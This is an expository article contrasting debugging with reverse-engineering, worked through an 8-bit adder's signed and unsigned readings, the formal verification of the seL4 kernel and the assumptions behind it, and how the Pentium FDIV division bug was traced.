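# Debugging and reverse-engineering: understanding a system from its design and from its physical form

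## What debugging and reverse-engineering each start from

Debugging means finding and removing the cause of a departure from a system's intended behaviour. Reverse-engineering means inferring a system's structure, function or purpose from the finished system. Both involve reading code, tracing wires, feeding in test inputs and watching what comes out, but they start from different information. A programmer debugging a payroll program knows what rate of tax it should deduct and looks for the line that deducts a different amount. An analyst opening an undocumented chip has the silicon but, at first, no statement of what it should do.

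Scientists also use "reverse-engineering" for things that nobody designed and that therefore have no blueprint to recover. Biologists use it for working out how a brain works from a map of its nerve cells, and computer scientists use it for neural networks, which are programs whose behaviour depends on a large table of numbers set by an automatic training process.

### The basic terms

A specification describes what a system should do and is separate from the system itself. The implementation is the program, circuit or network that does the work. Verification means checking that an implementation meets its specification, and validation means checking that the specification describes what people need.

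An implementation can pass verification while its specification fails validation. Suppose a shop orders a circuit that adds two whole numbers between 0 and 255 and keeps only the last eight binary digits of the sum. An engineer can verify the circuit completely by trying all 65,536 pairs of inputs. It may pass every test and still be useless at a till where bills run to 300 pounds. The mistake is then in the specification, and studying the circuit alone won't reveal it.

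The usual definition of reverse-engineering comes from Elliot Chikofsky and James Cross, who published a taxonomy in *IEEE Software* in 1990 because researchers and vendors were using the field's terms in conflicting ways. The IEEE-CS Technical Council on Software Engineering's *Reengineering & Reverse Engineering Terminology* reproduces their wording. Chikofsky and Cross define reverse-engineering as analyzing a system to identify its components and their relationships, and to represent the system "in another form or at a higher level of abstraction". Forward engineering is the ordinary process of moving from abstract designs to a physical implementation. They use a separate term, reengineering, for rebuilding the system in a new form.

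*GRASP/Ada* (Cross, 1991), a project report that includes a longer version of the taxonomy written with Chikofsky and Charles May, traces the term "reverse engineering" to hardware, where analysts typically worked without the original drawings to copy a competitor's or an enemy's product. Software engineers more often want to understand a program well enough to maintain it. Cross and his co-authors divide that work into redocumentation and design recovery. Redocumentation produces another view of the system from the system alone, such as a diagram of which procedures call which in a payroll program. Design recovery also uses knowledge of the subject area, outside information and reasoning under uncertainty to reach conclusions that direct examination cannot supply. For example, recognising that one of the payroll procedures calculates overtime requires knowing what overtime is.

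Some writers in the field use "specification" loosely. Cross and his co-authors apply it to any recorded document of the development process, including designs. *A Survey of Algorithmic Methods in IC Reverse Engineering* (Azriel, Speith and colleagues, 2021) uses it for whatever the reverse engineer is trying to produce. The looser usage is convenient, but it hides the fact that finding a fault in a circuit requires a statement from a source other than the circuit itself. A description of everything the circuit does includes its faults, so the circuit will always match it.

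### Levels of description

Engineers describe the same chip at five levels. At the bottom are transistors, which act as switches. A few transistors make a logic gate, which computes a simple function such as AND. Gates make modules, such as an adder or a memory. Modules carry out an algorithm, a step-by-step procedure, and the algorithm serves a purpose, such as totalling a bill.

The best-known version of this idea in the study of the brain comes from David Marr. In *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology*, Marr (1976) set out four levels similar to the engineer's: components such as transistors and neurons, mechanisms such as adders and memories, algorithms, and the theory of the overall computation. His example was the Fourier transform, which breaks a signal into its component frequencies. Someone with fast digital memory, adders and multipliers would use the Fast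 Fourier Transform algorithm, while someone with a laser and photographic plates would use an optical method. A person who knew only the plates or only the multipliers would have trouble seeing that both perform the same computation. Marr and Poggio, in *From Understanding Computation to Understanding Neural Circuitry*, called the four levels "nearly independent".

Marr later reduced the four levels to the three that most people now cite. For an adding machine, the computational level covers what the machine computes, which is addition, and why addition is the right operation for the job. The level of representation and algorithm covers how the machine represents numbers (in decimal or binary, for example) and what steps it follows, such as carrying a digit. The level of hardware implementation covers the cogs or transistors.

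Marr's top level covers what a system computes and why, but many of his readers have dropped the "why". Bechtel and Shagrir (2015), in *The Non-Redundant Contributions of Marr's Three Levels of Analysis*, argue that the "why" is essential and that finding it requires looking outside the mechanism. Their example is a group of neurons that receives signals coding the eye's velocity and sends out signals coding its position. The neurons integrate, meaning they add up velocity over time. Integration suits the task because the distance an eye has moved is the integral of its velocity. This is a fact about eyes, and a complete record of the neurons would not contain it. Bechtel and Shagrir also think Marr was too optimistic about how easily an investigator can find such facts in a system's surroundings, which seems right for systems less familiar than an eye muscle.

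Bechtel and Shagrir distinguish Marr's levels of analysis from levels of organisation, in which a whole is at a higher level than its parts. The engineer's ladder mixes the two. Transistors are parts of gates, and gates are parts of modules, but neither the algorithm nor the purpose is a larger piece of the chip made up of modules. An analyst who has grouped every transistor into gates and every gate into modules therefore still has to work out the algorithm and the purpose.

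### Why going down is easier than going up

An engineer turning a specification into a physical system can choose any implementation that works. A specification for addition allows many algorithms, each algorithm allows many arrangements of gates, and each gate allows several arrangements of transistors. Software now makes most of the lower-level choices. A synthesis tool turns a description of a chip into gates, and a compiler turns source code into machine instructions.

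An analyst working from a finished object back to its design wants the design that somebody actually had, or at least a faithful account of it, but the object is usually compatible with several designs. For example, a designer might write "multiply by 2", "add the number to itself", or "shift every digit one place to the left". In a binary circuit, all three can produce the same wiring, so the analyst can't tell from the wiring which one the designer wrote.

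Azriel and colleagues point out that the same logical function can also be built from different arrangements of gates, so a search for a known arrangement fails on even a slight variation. The analyst can compare behaviour instead, but must then work out which input of the unknown block corresponds to which input of the known one. A block with 16 unlabelled inputs has about 21 trillion possible orderings, so practical methods use shortcuts to avoid trying them all.

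Turning a design into a product also removes information. Fyrbiak, Strauß and colleagues (2019), in *Hardware Reverse Engineering*, list what is usually missing: meaningful names and comments, boundaries between modules, and the hierarchy showing which module belongs inside which. Synthesis can dissolve module boundaries and a compiler can discard variable names because the product works the same without them.

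Reasons are even harder to recover, because often nobody wrote them into the design. Cross and his co-authors discuss an argument by Spencer Rugaber and colleagues that a maintainer needs to know each design decision, the alternatives to it and the rationale for the choice. Their example is a hash table, a structure for looking things up quickly, whose storage compartments may have fixed or variable length. The code shows which kind the programmer chose but probably not why, so the maintainer must infer the reason, by which Cross and his co-authors mean that it is "guessed".

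A description extracted from a system by reverse-engineering may lack much of the designer's original thinking, but what it does contain should be true of the system as built. A designer's drawing can be less accurate because it reflects the designer's understanding of the problem and often isn't updated when the system changes.

Azriel and colleagues divide the reverse-engineering of a chip into two phases. The analyst first extracts a netlist, which is a list of a circuit's components and the connections between them, and then tries to work out from it what the circuit does. They regard the first phase as well understood but see many open questions in the second, starting with what would count as success. There is no agreed definition of "full understanding", and they write that the specification of a complex chip "rather resembles a story". Counting the gates that an analyst has identified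 can be misleading, because regular blocks such as arithmetic units often make up most of the gates and are easy to recognise, while the irregular control logic, a small share of the total, probably carries more of the information. Fyrbiak and colleagues are more confident. They hold that reverse-engineering will always succeed with enough resources, and that the real question is how many resources it takes. That is reasonable if success means recovering a circuit's connections or behaviour, but much less convincing if it means recovering the circuit's purpose, as even a very small circuit can show.

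### One adder, two verdicts

An 8-bit adder is a block of gates with eight wires for each of its two inputs and eight for its output. When the inputs are 11001000 and 01100100, the first six columns from the right contain at most one 1 each, so their output is 101100. The seventh column contains two 1s, which gives 0 and carries 1. The eighth contains one 1 plus the carry, which also gives 0 and carries 1. There is no ninth output wire, so the last carry is lost and the output is 00101100.

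Whether that is correct depends on what the patterns stand for. In the unsigned reading, the eight digits are worth 128, 64, 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1, and a pattern can stand for any number from 0 to 255. In two's complement, the usual way of writing negative numbers in computers, the leftmost digit is worth −128 instead of 128, so the range is −128 to 127. The pattern 11001000 stands for −128 + 64 + 8, or −56, in two's complement.

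| | Pattern | Unsigned reading | Two's-complement reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| First input | 11001000 | 200 | −56 |
| Second input | 01100100 | 100 | 100 |
| Output | 00101100 | 44 | 44 |
| Correct sum | | 300 | 44 |

Read as unsigned numbers, the output is wrong, because 300 does not fit in eight digits. Read as two's-complement numbers, it is right. The gates are identical. They compute

output = (a + b) mod 256,

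which is the sum with any multiple of 256 thrown away. The two readings of a pattern either agree or differ by exactly 256, so one circuit serves for both. Other inputs reverse the verdict. Put 01100100 on both sides and the output is 11001000. As unsigned arithmetic that is 100 + 100 = 200, which is correct. In two's complement the output stands for −56, which is wrong.

Only a specification can settle whether an 8-bit adder has a bug when it gives 44 as the unsigned sum of 200 and 100, and "unsigned" or "signed" may not be specific enough. The result is right for a counter that should start again from zero after 255, but wrong for brightening a photograph, where the sum should stop at 255, the brightest value available. An analyst with a perfect netlist and unlimited time cannot determine from the adder alone which behavior the designer wanted.

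Commercial processors leave the matter open in the same way. According to the *Intel Pentium Instruction Set Reference*, the ADD instruction does not distinguish between signed and unsigned numbers. The processor evaluates the result for both and records the outcomes in two one-digit markers, called flags. Adding 200 and 100 sets the carry flag, which marks a sum too large for the unsigned reading, and leaves the overflow flag, its signed counterpart, clear. *Flags Affected by Addition and Subtraction* explains that the programmer decides which flags to interpret and which to ignore.

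That gives the reverse engineer evidence from outside the adder. If the next instruction tests the carry flag, the programmer probably had unsigned numbers in mind. This evidence is good but not conclusive, because the programmer may have tested the wrong flag. In that case, the instruction the reverse engineer relies on is the bug.

The ambiguity can go deeper than numbers, to which logical function a device computes. Fresco, Copeland and Wolf (2021), in *The indeterminacy of computation*, describe a gate with two inputs whose output is high (1.0 to 1.5 volts) only when both inputs are high, and otherwise low (0.2 to 0.7 volts). The gate computes AND if high voltage stands for "true", but OR if low voltage does. They call this multiple specifiability, the inverse of the familiar idea that many devices can realise one function. Some philosophers reply that what a device computes depends on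 what its states represent, but they must then explain what makes a state represent anything. Another reply is to identify the computation with the voltages themselves, but then an electrical AND gate and a hydraulic one would not compute the same function, which Fresco and colleagues find implausible.

They acknowledge limits to their argument. An investigator cannot choose the physical description at will, because it is a scientific hypothesis about the device and can be tested like any other. Swapping the labels also doesn't always change the function. When every 0 becomes a 1 and every 1 a 0, a NOT gate is still a NOT gate, and a full adder (the circuit that handles one column of an addition) is still a full adder. The uncertainty about 44 therefore has a different source. Everyone agrees which voltage is a 1, but it is unclear whether the leftmost 1 is worth 128 or −128.

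### Four kinds of claim

The adder makes it possible to separate four things that people may mean when they claim to understand a system.

- What the parts and connections are. These gates, joined in this order, make up the circuit.
- What the system does. For every pair of inputs it puts out their sum modulo 256.
- What it is for. It totals unsigned prices, say, or tracks a temperature that can fall below zero.
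- How it came to be that way. A synthesis tool produced it from a plus sign in somebody's code, or an engineer laid it out by hand to save space.

Different facts about a system need different evidence. A careful analyst can establish its parts and connections by examining the object. In principle, the system's behavior follows from these. For the 8-bit adder, testing alone can establish the behavior, because there are only 65,536 possible pairs of inputs. A 64-bit adder has about 3.4 × 10^38 pairs, too many to test, so a claim about every input has to rest on reasoning from the circuit's structure. Establishing what a system is for requires evidence about its users and surroundings. Establishing how it came to be requires records, witnesses or traces left by the process that produced it.

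Cross and his co-authors use a similar scheme for understanding software, borrowed from Mehdi Harandi and Jim Ning. It has four views: the program's basic elements, the relations between them, the function of a component, and the setting in which the program operates. They see one conceptual leap between the relations and the function, and another between the function and the setting, where the question changes from "what" to "why". The scheme treats parts and connections as two views and has no separate view for history.

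*The Levels of Understanding framework, revised* (Poggio, 2012), written three decades after Poggio's work with Marr, added learning and evolution to the list of levels, above computation. Poggio argued that a description of how a system learns may be deeper and more useful than a description of what it has learned. He also printed an objection from a colleague, Joel Leibo, who could not see how anyone would give a complete description of a system at the "level" of evolution, and asked whether evolution was just another learning algorithm. The objection has force against calling evolution a "level", but it does not refute the weaker claim that a system's origin is a separate question, and that a person may know a great deal about how a system arose and very little about what its parts do.

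### Where the two activities overlap

In practice, few investigators start with a complete specification or with nothing at all. Debuggers often lack the documents they have in the textbook picture. Cross and his co-authors observe that the people who maintain a program are generally not the people who designed it, and that the written design falls out of date as others modify the code. The maintainer must then reverse-engineer the program before correcting it. The same report cites an estimate that understanding the program may account for as much as 90% of the cost of maintenance. In their account, reverse-engineering helps the programmer locate the defective component but does not itself find or remove the error.

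Reverse engineers often have more to work with than the object itself. Azriel and colleagues describe a 1999 study in which Hansen and colleagues recovered the high-level structure of a set of standard test circuits from their netlists. The analysts used the original wire names, which were still in the netlists, and looked for standard components that appeared in manufacturers' data books. Even an analyst with no documents knows something about how people usually build such things, and Fyrbiak and colleagues treat that prior knowledge as a large part of what separates an expert from a novice. An engineer who has seen many adders will recognise the next one quickly. That recognition draws on other people's designs as well as on the object, so a claim to have worked out a function from the hardware "alone" needs checking against what the analyst already knew.

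## The seL4 kernel: a program proved against its specification

seL4 is a small operating-system kernel whose developers have published its source code, a specification written in formal logic, and a computer-checked proof that the code meets the specification. The analyst of an undocumented chip has none of these. Checking a system with such a proof is called formal verification. Unlike testing, which covers only the runs that somebody tried, a proof covers every possible run.

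A kernel is the part of an operating system that runs in the processor's most privileged mode, with unlimited access to the hardware. It controls memory and processor time and keeps programs from interfering with one another, so a fault in it can crash or expose everything else on the machine. Heiser (2026), one of seL4's developers, writes in the overview *seL4* that mainstream operating systems have tens of millions of lines of code. At the usual estimate of one to three bugs per thousand lines, they contain thousands of faults. seL4 is a microkernel, which means that file storage, networking and nearly all device drivers run as ordinary programs outside the privileged mode. This leaves a kernel small enough for people to reason about completely. seL4 runs in autonomous aircraft and in electric cars made by NIO.

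### What the specification states

Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009), in *seL4*, reported the first proof that a complete general-purpose kernel meets its specification. Their abstract specification describes what each request to the kernel does, but not how the kernel does it. It defines whatever a program outside the kernel can observe, such as the binary format of a request and the error that a malformed request produces. Where several results would be acceptable, the implementation may produce any of them.

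One example is scheduling, the choice of which thread runs next. A thread is a sequence of instructions that the processor can run in turn with others. The abstract specification allows the kernel to run any thread that is ready, or the idle thread, which is a placeholder for times when there is no work. A second layer, the executable specification, narrows the choice. To produce this layer, the team wrote a prototype in Haskell, a programming language close to mathematical notation, and used a tool to translate it into logic. They then rewrote the kernel by hand in C, partly for speed and partly because the software needed to run Haskell programs is much bigger than the kernel.

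| Layer | Size in 2009 | What it settles about scheduling |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract specification | 4,900 lines of logic | Run any ready thread, or the idle thread |
| Executable specification | 13,000 lines of logic, from 5,700 lines of Haskell | Search by priority, with threads of equal priority taking turns |
| Implementation | 8,700 lines of C | How the queues of threads sit in memory |

### Refinement

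Klein and colleagues proved that the C code refines the abstract specification, which means that the specification allows every behaviour of the code. The specification can also allow behaviours that the code never produces. For example, it allows threads to run in many orders, and the code may use only one of them.

A kernel has far too many states for anyone to check one at a time, just as nobody can try every pair of inputs to a 64-bit adder. The proof therefore treats the specification and the program as two machines that move from state to state, and compares single steps. It uses a relation R, which holds between a state σ of the specification and a state s of the program when s represents σ correctly. For example, the abstract specification keeps its record of permissions as a tree, while the layer below stores the same record as a linked list. R pairs each tree with the lists that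 encode it. For every kind of step, the team had to prove this:

if R(σ, s) holds and the program can move from s to s′, then the specification allows a move from σ to some σ′ for which R(σ′, s′) holds.

If the two machines start in matching states, they still match after any number of steps. These steps include the kernel's own operations, interrupts, and the actions of ordinary programs. The model lets ordinary programs change the memory they can reach in any way, so the theorem covers both buggy and malicious programs.

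The team carried out the proof in two stages, from the abstract specification to the executable one and from there to the C code. About 80% of the effort in the first stage went into proving more than 150 invariants, which are statements that hold before and after every kernel operation. One invariant is that each link in a two-way list points to the correct neighbour. Adding an item briefly breaks this invariant, so the team had to show that the operation restores it and that no other part of the kernel disturbs it.

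Klein and colleagues also proved that every call to the kernel finishes and returns. The condition above does not guarantee this, because a program that never answered a request would never give a forbidden answer.

### How a wrong program can pass

Suppose the specification of a sorting program requires only that the output be sorted. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification, because an empty list has no two items in the wrong order. A program that always returns [7] meets it too. A proof that either program meets the specification would be valid.

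The missing clause must require each value to appear the same number of times in the output as in the input. If it required only that the same values appear in both lists, a program could turn [3,1,3] into [1,3] and pass. Adding this clause makes [1,2,3] the only acceptable answer to [3,1,2].

seL4's abstract rule for scheduling is loose in the same way. A kernel that ran the idle thread forever would satisfy that rule, and the machine would do no work. The real kernel behaves better because the executable specification requires a search for a ready thread, and the team proved the C code against that layer too. But someone who read only the abstract rule could not conclude that any useful program would ever run.

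Klein and colleagues write that a cynic might say the proof shows only that the code has the same bugs as the specification. They accept the general point, but reply that the abstract specification is a third the size of the C code when both are in the same notation, and that its simpler concepts make it easier to check. The proof also rules out whole classes of error, such as reading through an invalid memory address.

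Heiser adds that people's expectations of a specification are informal, so no proof can show that it meets them all. Researchers can still prove particular properties of the specification. For seL4, they have proved that the kernel can stop one program from altering another's data without permission (integrity), obtaining its secret information (confidentiality) or taking its resources (availability). In the sorting example, a similar check that the output is always as long as the input would have exposed the empty list.

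The developers also keep testing code they have already proved. *seL4 Proofs*, a page from the seL4 Foundation, which maintains the kernel, explains that some of these tests check whether the specification describes what the developers intended (validation, in the terms used here).

### What testing and proof found

Before work on the C proof began in earnest, student projects and an adaptation of the kernel to Intel-type processors had uncovered 16 defects in the implementation. The proof uncovered another 144, which shows how much ordinary use had missed. The two counts are not a fair comparison of testing and proof, because the proof came second and the earlier use was hardly a systematic search. Many of the 144 were simple mistakes, including typing errors and misreadings of the specification, and many could have crashed the kernel or opened a security hole.

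One of them concerned interrupts, the signals that devices send when they need the processor to respond. On Arm processors, the interrupt controller returns 255 when no interrupt is waiting. Most of the code tested for 255, but in one place it tested for zero. Someone reading the code without being told what the controller returns could see that the tests were inconsistent, but not which was wrong.

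The first stage of the proof also led to about 300 changes in the abstract specification and 200 in the executable one. Roughly half of these corrected errors in the algorithms or the design, such as missing checks on a user's input, and the rest made the proof easier. So even with a full specification, a mismatch shows only that the specification and the implementation disagree, and somebody still has to decide which one to change.

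Designing and programming the kernel took 2.2 person-years, including the Haskell prototype, while the proof took about 20. Of those, 11 were spent on seL4 itself and nine on tools and methods that other projects could reuse. The proof and its supporting libraries ran to 200,000 lines. Klein and colleagues expected that proving a second kernel of the same kind would take about six person-years.

Later changes could also take a lot of work. One new feature changed less than 5% of the code but needed about a person-year of further proof, because it broke assumptions that the rest of the kernel relied on.

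### What the proof rests on

The 2009 theorem depends on several unproved assumptions. Klein and colleagues named most of them, and the seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* gives the current list.

- **Compiler.** The 2009 proof stopped at the C source code, so it depended on the compiler to translate that code correctly.
- **Hand-written assembly.** Some instructions have no equivalent in C, including those for entering and leaving the kernel. The Arm version has about 340 lines of them.
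- **Start-up code.** About 1,200 lines load the kernel and set up its first state. The proof begins after they have finished, so it takes for granted that the program and the specification start in matching states.
- **Hardware.** The processor must work as the formal model describes. The kernel must also use certain operations correctly, such as those that manage the cache, a small fast store of recently used memory.
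- **Devices.** Some devices can write to memory without going through the processor. The system must have none of these, or they must not overwrite the kernel.

Virtual memory, the hardware mechanism that separates programs' memory, is a partial exception. The developers proved that the kernel meets a set of conditions under which its own use of memory is safe, but they chose the conditions themselves, and the proof-checker could not detect a missing one.

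The proof also depends on Isabelle/HOL, the program that checked it. The seL4 Foundation considers an error there very unlikely, because only a small part of the program has to be correct and a separate checker can verify the result. The Foundation tells anyone worried about the proof to worry about its assumptions instead.

### From source code to machine code

Source code does not guarantee what a compiler produces, as the computer scientist Ken Thompson pointed out in a 1984 lecture. *Translation Validation for a Verified OS Kernel* (Sewell, Myreen and Klein, 2013) extended the seL4 proof to the machine code that the processor runs. The paper cites a study by Yang and colleagues that found 325 previously unknown defects in 11 C compilers. One of these compilers, CompCert, had its own proof of correctness, and all five of its defects were in a part that the proof did not cover.

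Sewell and colleagues checked the machine code the compiler had produced for this one program, rather than proving the compiler itself correct. This method is called translation validation. They started from the same logical model of the C code that the 2009 proof had used. A tool converted the machine code into mathematical functions, using a formal description of the Arm processor's instructions. They turned both into diagrams of simple steps and used automatic solvers to search for an input on which the two would behave differently. If no such input can exist, the machine code does what the C code does. For most loops they used induction, matching a point in the C loop with a point in the machine-code loop and showing that the two correspond on every pass.

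They tried this on GCC, a widely used compiler, at two optimisation settings. At the lower level there were 260 pairs of functions, and the proof succeeded for all 234 that the method attempted. Of the other 26, 21 were hardware operations that the 2009 proof had also left out. At the higher level, the usual one for seL4, the proof succeeded for 145 of 225 pairs and failed for 18. Most of those failures came from loops that the compiler had rearranged so much that the search could not match them up. They are gaps in the proof, not evidence of a compiler mistake. Using the lower level made the kernel's operations 15 to 20% slower.

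Sewell and colleagues found no genuine compiler errors, although the seL4 team had met some earlier and worked around them. Sewell's team did find small mismatches between the compiler's rules for C and those in the proof. For instance, a C compiler may assume that a program never treats the same memory as two different types of data, but kernels sometimes have to do this.

The extended proof depends on the comparison tools and the formal description of the processor, but no longer on the compiler. Myreen and another researcher, Fox, had tested that description extensively against real chips. Heiser notes that nothing yet guarantees that a given processor matches its description, and checking a manufactured chip against its drawing is a separate task.

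### The proofs in 2026

The proof files are now well over a million lines long, according to Heiser. Which properties they prove depends on the type of processor and on how the user configures the kernel. The table shows the most fully verified configuration for each processor type. It combines the seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations* with newer announcements from its *seL4 News*.

| Processor | C code meets specification | Integrity | Confidentiality | Machine code matches C |
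|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit Arm | Proved | Proved | Proved | Proved |
| 64-bit Arm | Proved | Proved | Proved | Not listed |
| 64-bit RISC-V | Proved | Proved | Proved | Sources differ |
| 64-bit Intel-type (x86) | Proved | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed |

Two sources differ on whether the machine-code proofs cover RISC-V, an open processor design. *The seL4 verification project*, a page by Trustworthy Systems, the group that created the kernel, includes RISC-V among those proofs, but the seL4 Foundation's list of configurations does not.

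In 2026 the company Proofcraft completed the confidentiality proof for 64-bit Arm. It also finished a correctness proof on RISC-V for a version of the kernel that controls how much processor time each task may use. All the proofs apply to a kernel running on a single processor core, and work on proofs for several cores is under way.

The confidentiality proof covers only the ways information can leak in the formal model, which does not include timing. It therefore does not rule out a program learning a secret by measuring how long another program takes to run.

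### A crash in a verified configuration

On 22 July 2026, the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026) disclosed a fault that could crash the kernel on 32-bit Arm processors, including in configurations with a completed proof. The fault affected every earlier version in configurations that did not use the processor's virtual machine support.

The fault occurred when a program asked the kernel to tidy the cache for a block of memory that had lost its address. The program could still have permission to use the block, and the kernel did not check whether the address was still valid. The processor raised an error while the kernel itself was running, and the whole system stopped. Only a program with fairly wide authority over memory could trigger the fault, and two common frameworks for building seL4 systems don't normally give their components that authority. The Foundation still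 rated the fault critical.

The Foundation traces the missing check to the proof's assumption that cache operations cannot disturb the kernel, so the proof did not require the check. Klein and colleagues had stated in 2009 that this assumption held only if the kernel used the operations correctly, and that they relied on ordinary testing to check that it did.

The Foundation argues that a short list of assumptions is an advantage because reviewers can concentrate on a few small pieces of code instead of thousands of lines. That is broadly right, but reviewers could easily have missed this fault. The cache-maintenance instructions probably worked correctly. The kernel used them on an address that was no longer valid, and a reviewer could find that mistake only by tracing how the kernel came to call them.

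It also affects how to read the project's safety record. Before this release, the Foundation had reported no functional correctness defects in verified code since 2009, and small defects in every class of unverified code. The crash is consistent with that report because the proof never covered the behaviour of the cache. But a "verified configuration" contains both verified and unverified code, so a defect in the unverified code can still stop a user's machine.

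The same release fixed a second fault in verified Arm configurations, which let one thread overwrite a register value belonging to another. This fault was in the code that switches between threads, which the proof also assumed was correct. A third fault let a malicious program run its own code with the kernel's privileges, but only in an unverified Intel-type configuration. The Foundation credits the new RISC-V proof, and a related one in progress for 64-bit Arm, with exposing several of the issues fixed in the release.

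Before the next version, 17.0.0, the developers audited the parts of the code in verified configurations that the proofs do not cover. The audit led to further security fixes, and the AI company Anthropic reported several of the problems.

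## The Pentium division bug: one fault traced from outputs, design rules and silicon

The seL4 proofs assume that the processor works as described, but Intel's Pentium, released in 1993, did not. For certain pairs of numbers, its division instruction, FDIV, gave the same wrong answer every time. In 1994 an outside engineer used only the wrong answers to work out how the divider operated. Thirty years later another investigator read the faulty circuit from the chip itself, so the two reconstructions can be compared.

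### How the fault came to light

Intel's engineers found the fault in May or June 1994. The company prepared a corrected design but did not announce the problem. *How Bad Is the Pentium FPU Bug?* (Gwennap, 1994) reports that virtually every Pentium shipped by the end of that year had the fault.

Thomas Nicely, a mathematician at Lynchburg College in Virginia, found the bug independently while adding up the reciprocals of twin primes, which are pairs of primes that differ by two, such as 11 and 13. *Pentium FDIV flaw* (Nicely, 2011) describes how he noticed on 4 October 1994 that a Pentium and an older Intel 486 gave totals that differed by far more than rounding could explain. He traced the difference to a single pair of primes and found that the Pentium was getting 1/824633702441 wrong.

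Nicely had no design documents, so he located the fault by elimination. He first suspected his compiler, which had already proved to have a bug, but the same error appeared in a spreadsheet and in a program written in another language. A second Pentium, with another manufacturer's motherboard, gave the same wrong answer, while a 486 machine with the same type of connection between its components gave the right answer. The error disappeared when he switched off the Pentium's floating-point unit, the part of the chip that handles fractions and very large numbers. On 22 October he tried a third Pentium, on display in an office-supply shop, and was then certain the chip was at fault. He reported the fault to Intel two days later. After six days without a useful answer, he emailed about a dozen writers and magazines.

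In November Tim Coe, who designed floating-point hardware at Vitesse Semiconductor, found a division with a much larger error.

| | Correct | Faulty Pentium |
|---|---|---|
| 4195835 ÷ 3145727 | 1.333820449… | 1.333739068… |
| That quotient × 3145727 | 4195835 | 4195579 |

The Pentium's quotient is wrong from the fifth significant digit. Multiplying it by the divisor should give back the original number, but the result is 256 too small.

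Computers cannot store most fractions exactly, so nearly every division involves some rounding, and there has to be a limit on acceptable error. For the Pentium, that limit came from IEEE 754, a public standard adopted in 1985, which requires the result of a basic operation to be accurate to the last digit that the format can hold. *The Truth Behind the Pentium Bug* (Halfhill, 1995) points out that Pentium owners had paid for a chip that met IEEE standards and had not received one. The 8-bit adder came with no such standard, but anyone with a Pentium could show that 1.3337 was wrong without seeing any Intel documents. Intel accepted that this was a fault but disputed how much it mattered.

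### Division in base 4

In long division, each step consists of finding how many times the divisor goes into what is left, subtracting that multiple, and moving along one place. Each digit of the quotient must be exactly right. The 486 divided this way in binary, producing one bit of the quotient per clock cycle.

The Pentium used a faster method called SRT, after Sweeney, Robertson and Tocher, who each devised it in the late 1950s. It works in base 4, so each step produces two binary digits. Its quotient digits are −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, instead of the usual 0 to 3. A digit can be slightly too large, because a later negative digit can correct for it. These digits also suit the hardware, which can double a binary number by shifting it one place but needs an extra addition to triple it.

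Edelman (1997), in *The Mathematics of the Pentium Division Bug*, gives the rule. The dividend and the divisor d are first scaled to lie between 1 and 2, and the dividend becomes the starting remainder, p₀. At each step the chip chooses a digit qₖ and computes

pₖ₊₁ = 4(pₖ − qₖd).

The quotient is q₀ + q₁/4 + q₂/16 + … . Edelman's example divides 1.875 by 1:

| Remainder | Digit chosen | Next remainder |
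|---|---|---|
| 1.875 | 2 | 4(1.875 − 2) = −0.5 |
| −0.5 | −1 | 4(−0.5 + 1) = 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 4(2 − 2) = 0 |

The quotient is 2 − 1/4 + 2/16, which is 1.875. The chip could also have chosen 0 in the second step. The next remainder and the next digit would then both have been −2, and the quotient 2 + 0 − 2/16, which is also 1.875.

This freedom is limited because the remaining digits can add up to at most 2 + 2/4 + 2/16 + …, or 8/3, which happens when they are all 2. The remainder must therefore stay between −8/3 and 8/3 times the divisor, or no choice of digits can account for it. To keep it there, the chip has to choose a digit within 2/3 of the ratio p/d.

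| Digit | Ratios p/d for which it is safe |
|---|---|
| 2 | 4/3 to 8/3 |
| 1 | 1/3 to 5/3 |
| 0 | −2/3 to 2/3 |
| −1 | −5/3 to −1/3 |
| −2 | −8/3 to −4/3 |

Neighbouring ranges overlap. Between 4/3 and 5/3, for example, either 1 or 2 will do, but above 5/3 only 2 is safe.

Suppose the ratio is 2.5 and the chip chooses 0. All the later digits together can add at most 2/4 + 2/16 + …, or 2/3, so the quotient will be too small. Gwennap's description of the method as "somewhat self-correcting" is true only inside the overlaps. Edelman calls it a popular misconception that SRT can recover from an invalid digit.

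### The table and its bounds

Calculating p/d at each step would itself be a division, so the chip looks up the quotient digit in a table of 2,048 cells, using only the leading binary digits of p and d. Four digits of the divisor select one of 16 columns, each spanning 1/16. Seven digits of the remainder select one of 128 rows, each spanning 1/8, from −8 to 8.

Each cell covers a range of divisors and remainders, and its digit must be safe for every combination that can lead to it. Halfhill reports that 1,066 cells were meant to hold values. The others lie beyond the 8/3 limits, where no remainder should fall, and Intel filled them with 0.

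The fault lies along the upper limit. In the column for divisors from 1.0625 up to 1.125, the largest permitted remainder is just under 3 (8/3 × 1.125), so a division can use the cell for remainders from 2.875 to 3. That cell should hold 2, but in the faulty Pentium it holds 0.

The way the chip adds makes these limits harder to work out. Passing carries from digit to digit takes time, so the chip stores the remainder as two numbers, a sum without its carries and the carries themselves. *Intel's $475 million error* (Shirriff, 2024) illustrates this in decimal with 499 + 222. The sum without carries is 611, the carries are worth 110, and adding the two gives 721.

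To find the right row of the table, the chip cuts both numbers to their leading seven binary digits and then adds them. This can lose more than cutting their sum would. For example, if both numbers are 0.1, their sum is 0.2, which belongs in the row from 0.125 to 0.25. But the chip cuts each number to 0 before adding, so it uses the row below.

A cell's digit must therefore also be safe for remainders that belong one cell higher. Designers allow for this by lowering some of the table's boundaries by 1/8, the height of one cell. For example, they lower the top of the region for 1, because a slightly larger remainder might end up in the same cell. The top of the region for 2 must stay where it is. Lookups only sometimes land one cell too low, so the highest cells still need their 2s. In the faulty table, this top boundary is one cell too low.

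### What happens at an empty cell

*Anatomy of the Pentium Bug* (Pratt, 1995) follows the remainder after a bad lookup. With a divisor just under 1.125 and a remainder just under 3, the chip should subtract twice the divisor, about 2.25, leaving about 0.75, and then multiply by 4 to get about 3 again. But the bad table entry gives 0 instead of 2, so the chip subtracts nothing and gets about 12. The remainder is stored in two's complement with a leftmost digit worth −8, so 12 has the same bit pattern as −4. That is also outside the permitted range, so the table gives 0 again. Multiplying by 4 produces −16, which has the same pattern as 0, so the whole remainder is lost.

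The same fault affects divisors just under 1.3125, 1.5, 1.6875 and 1.875. There the chip loses 4 instead of 3.

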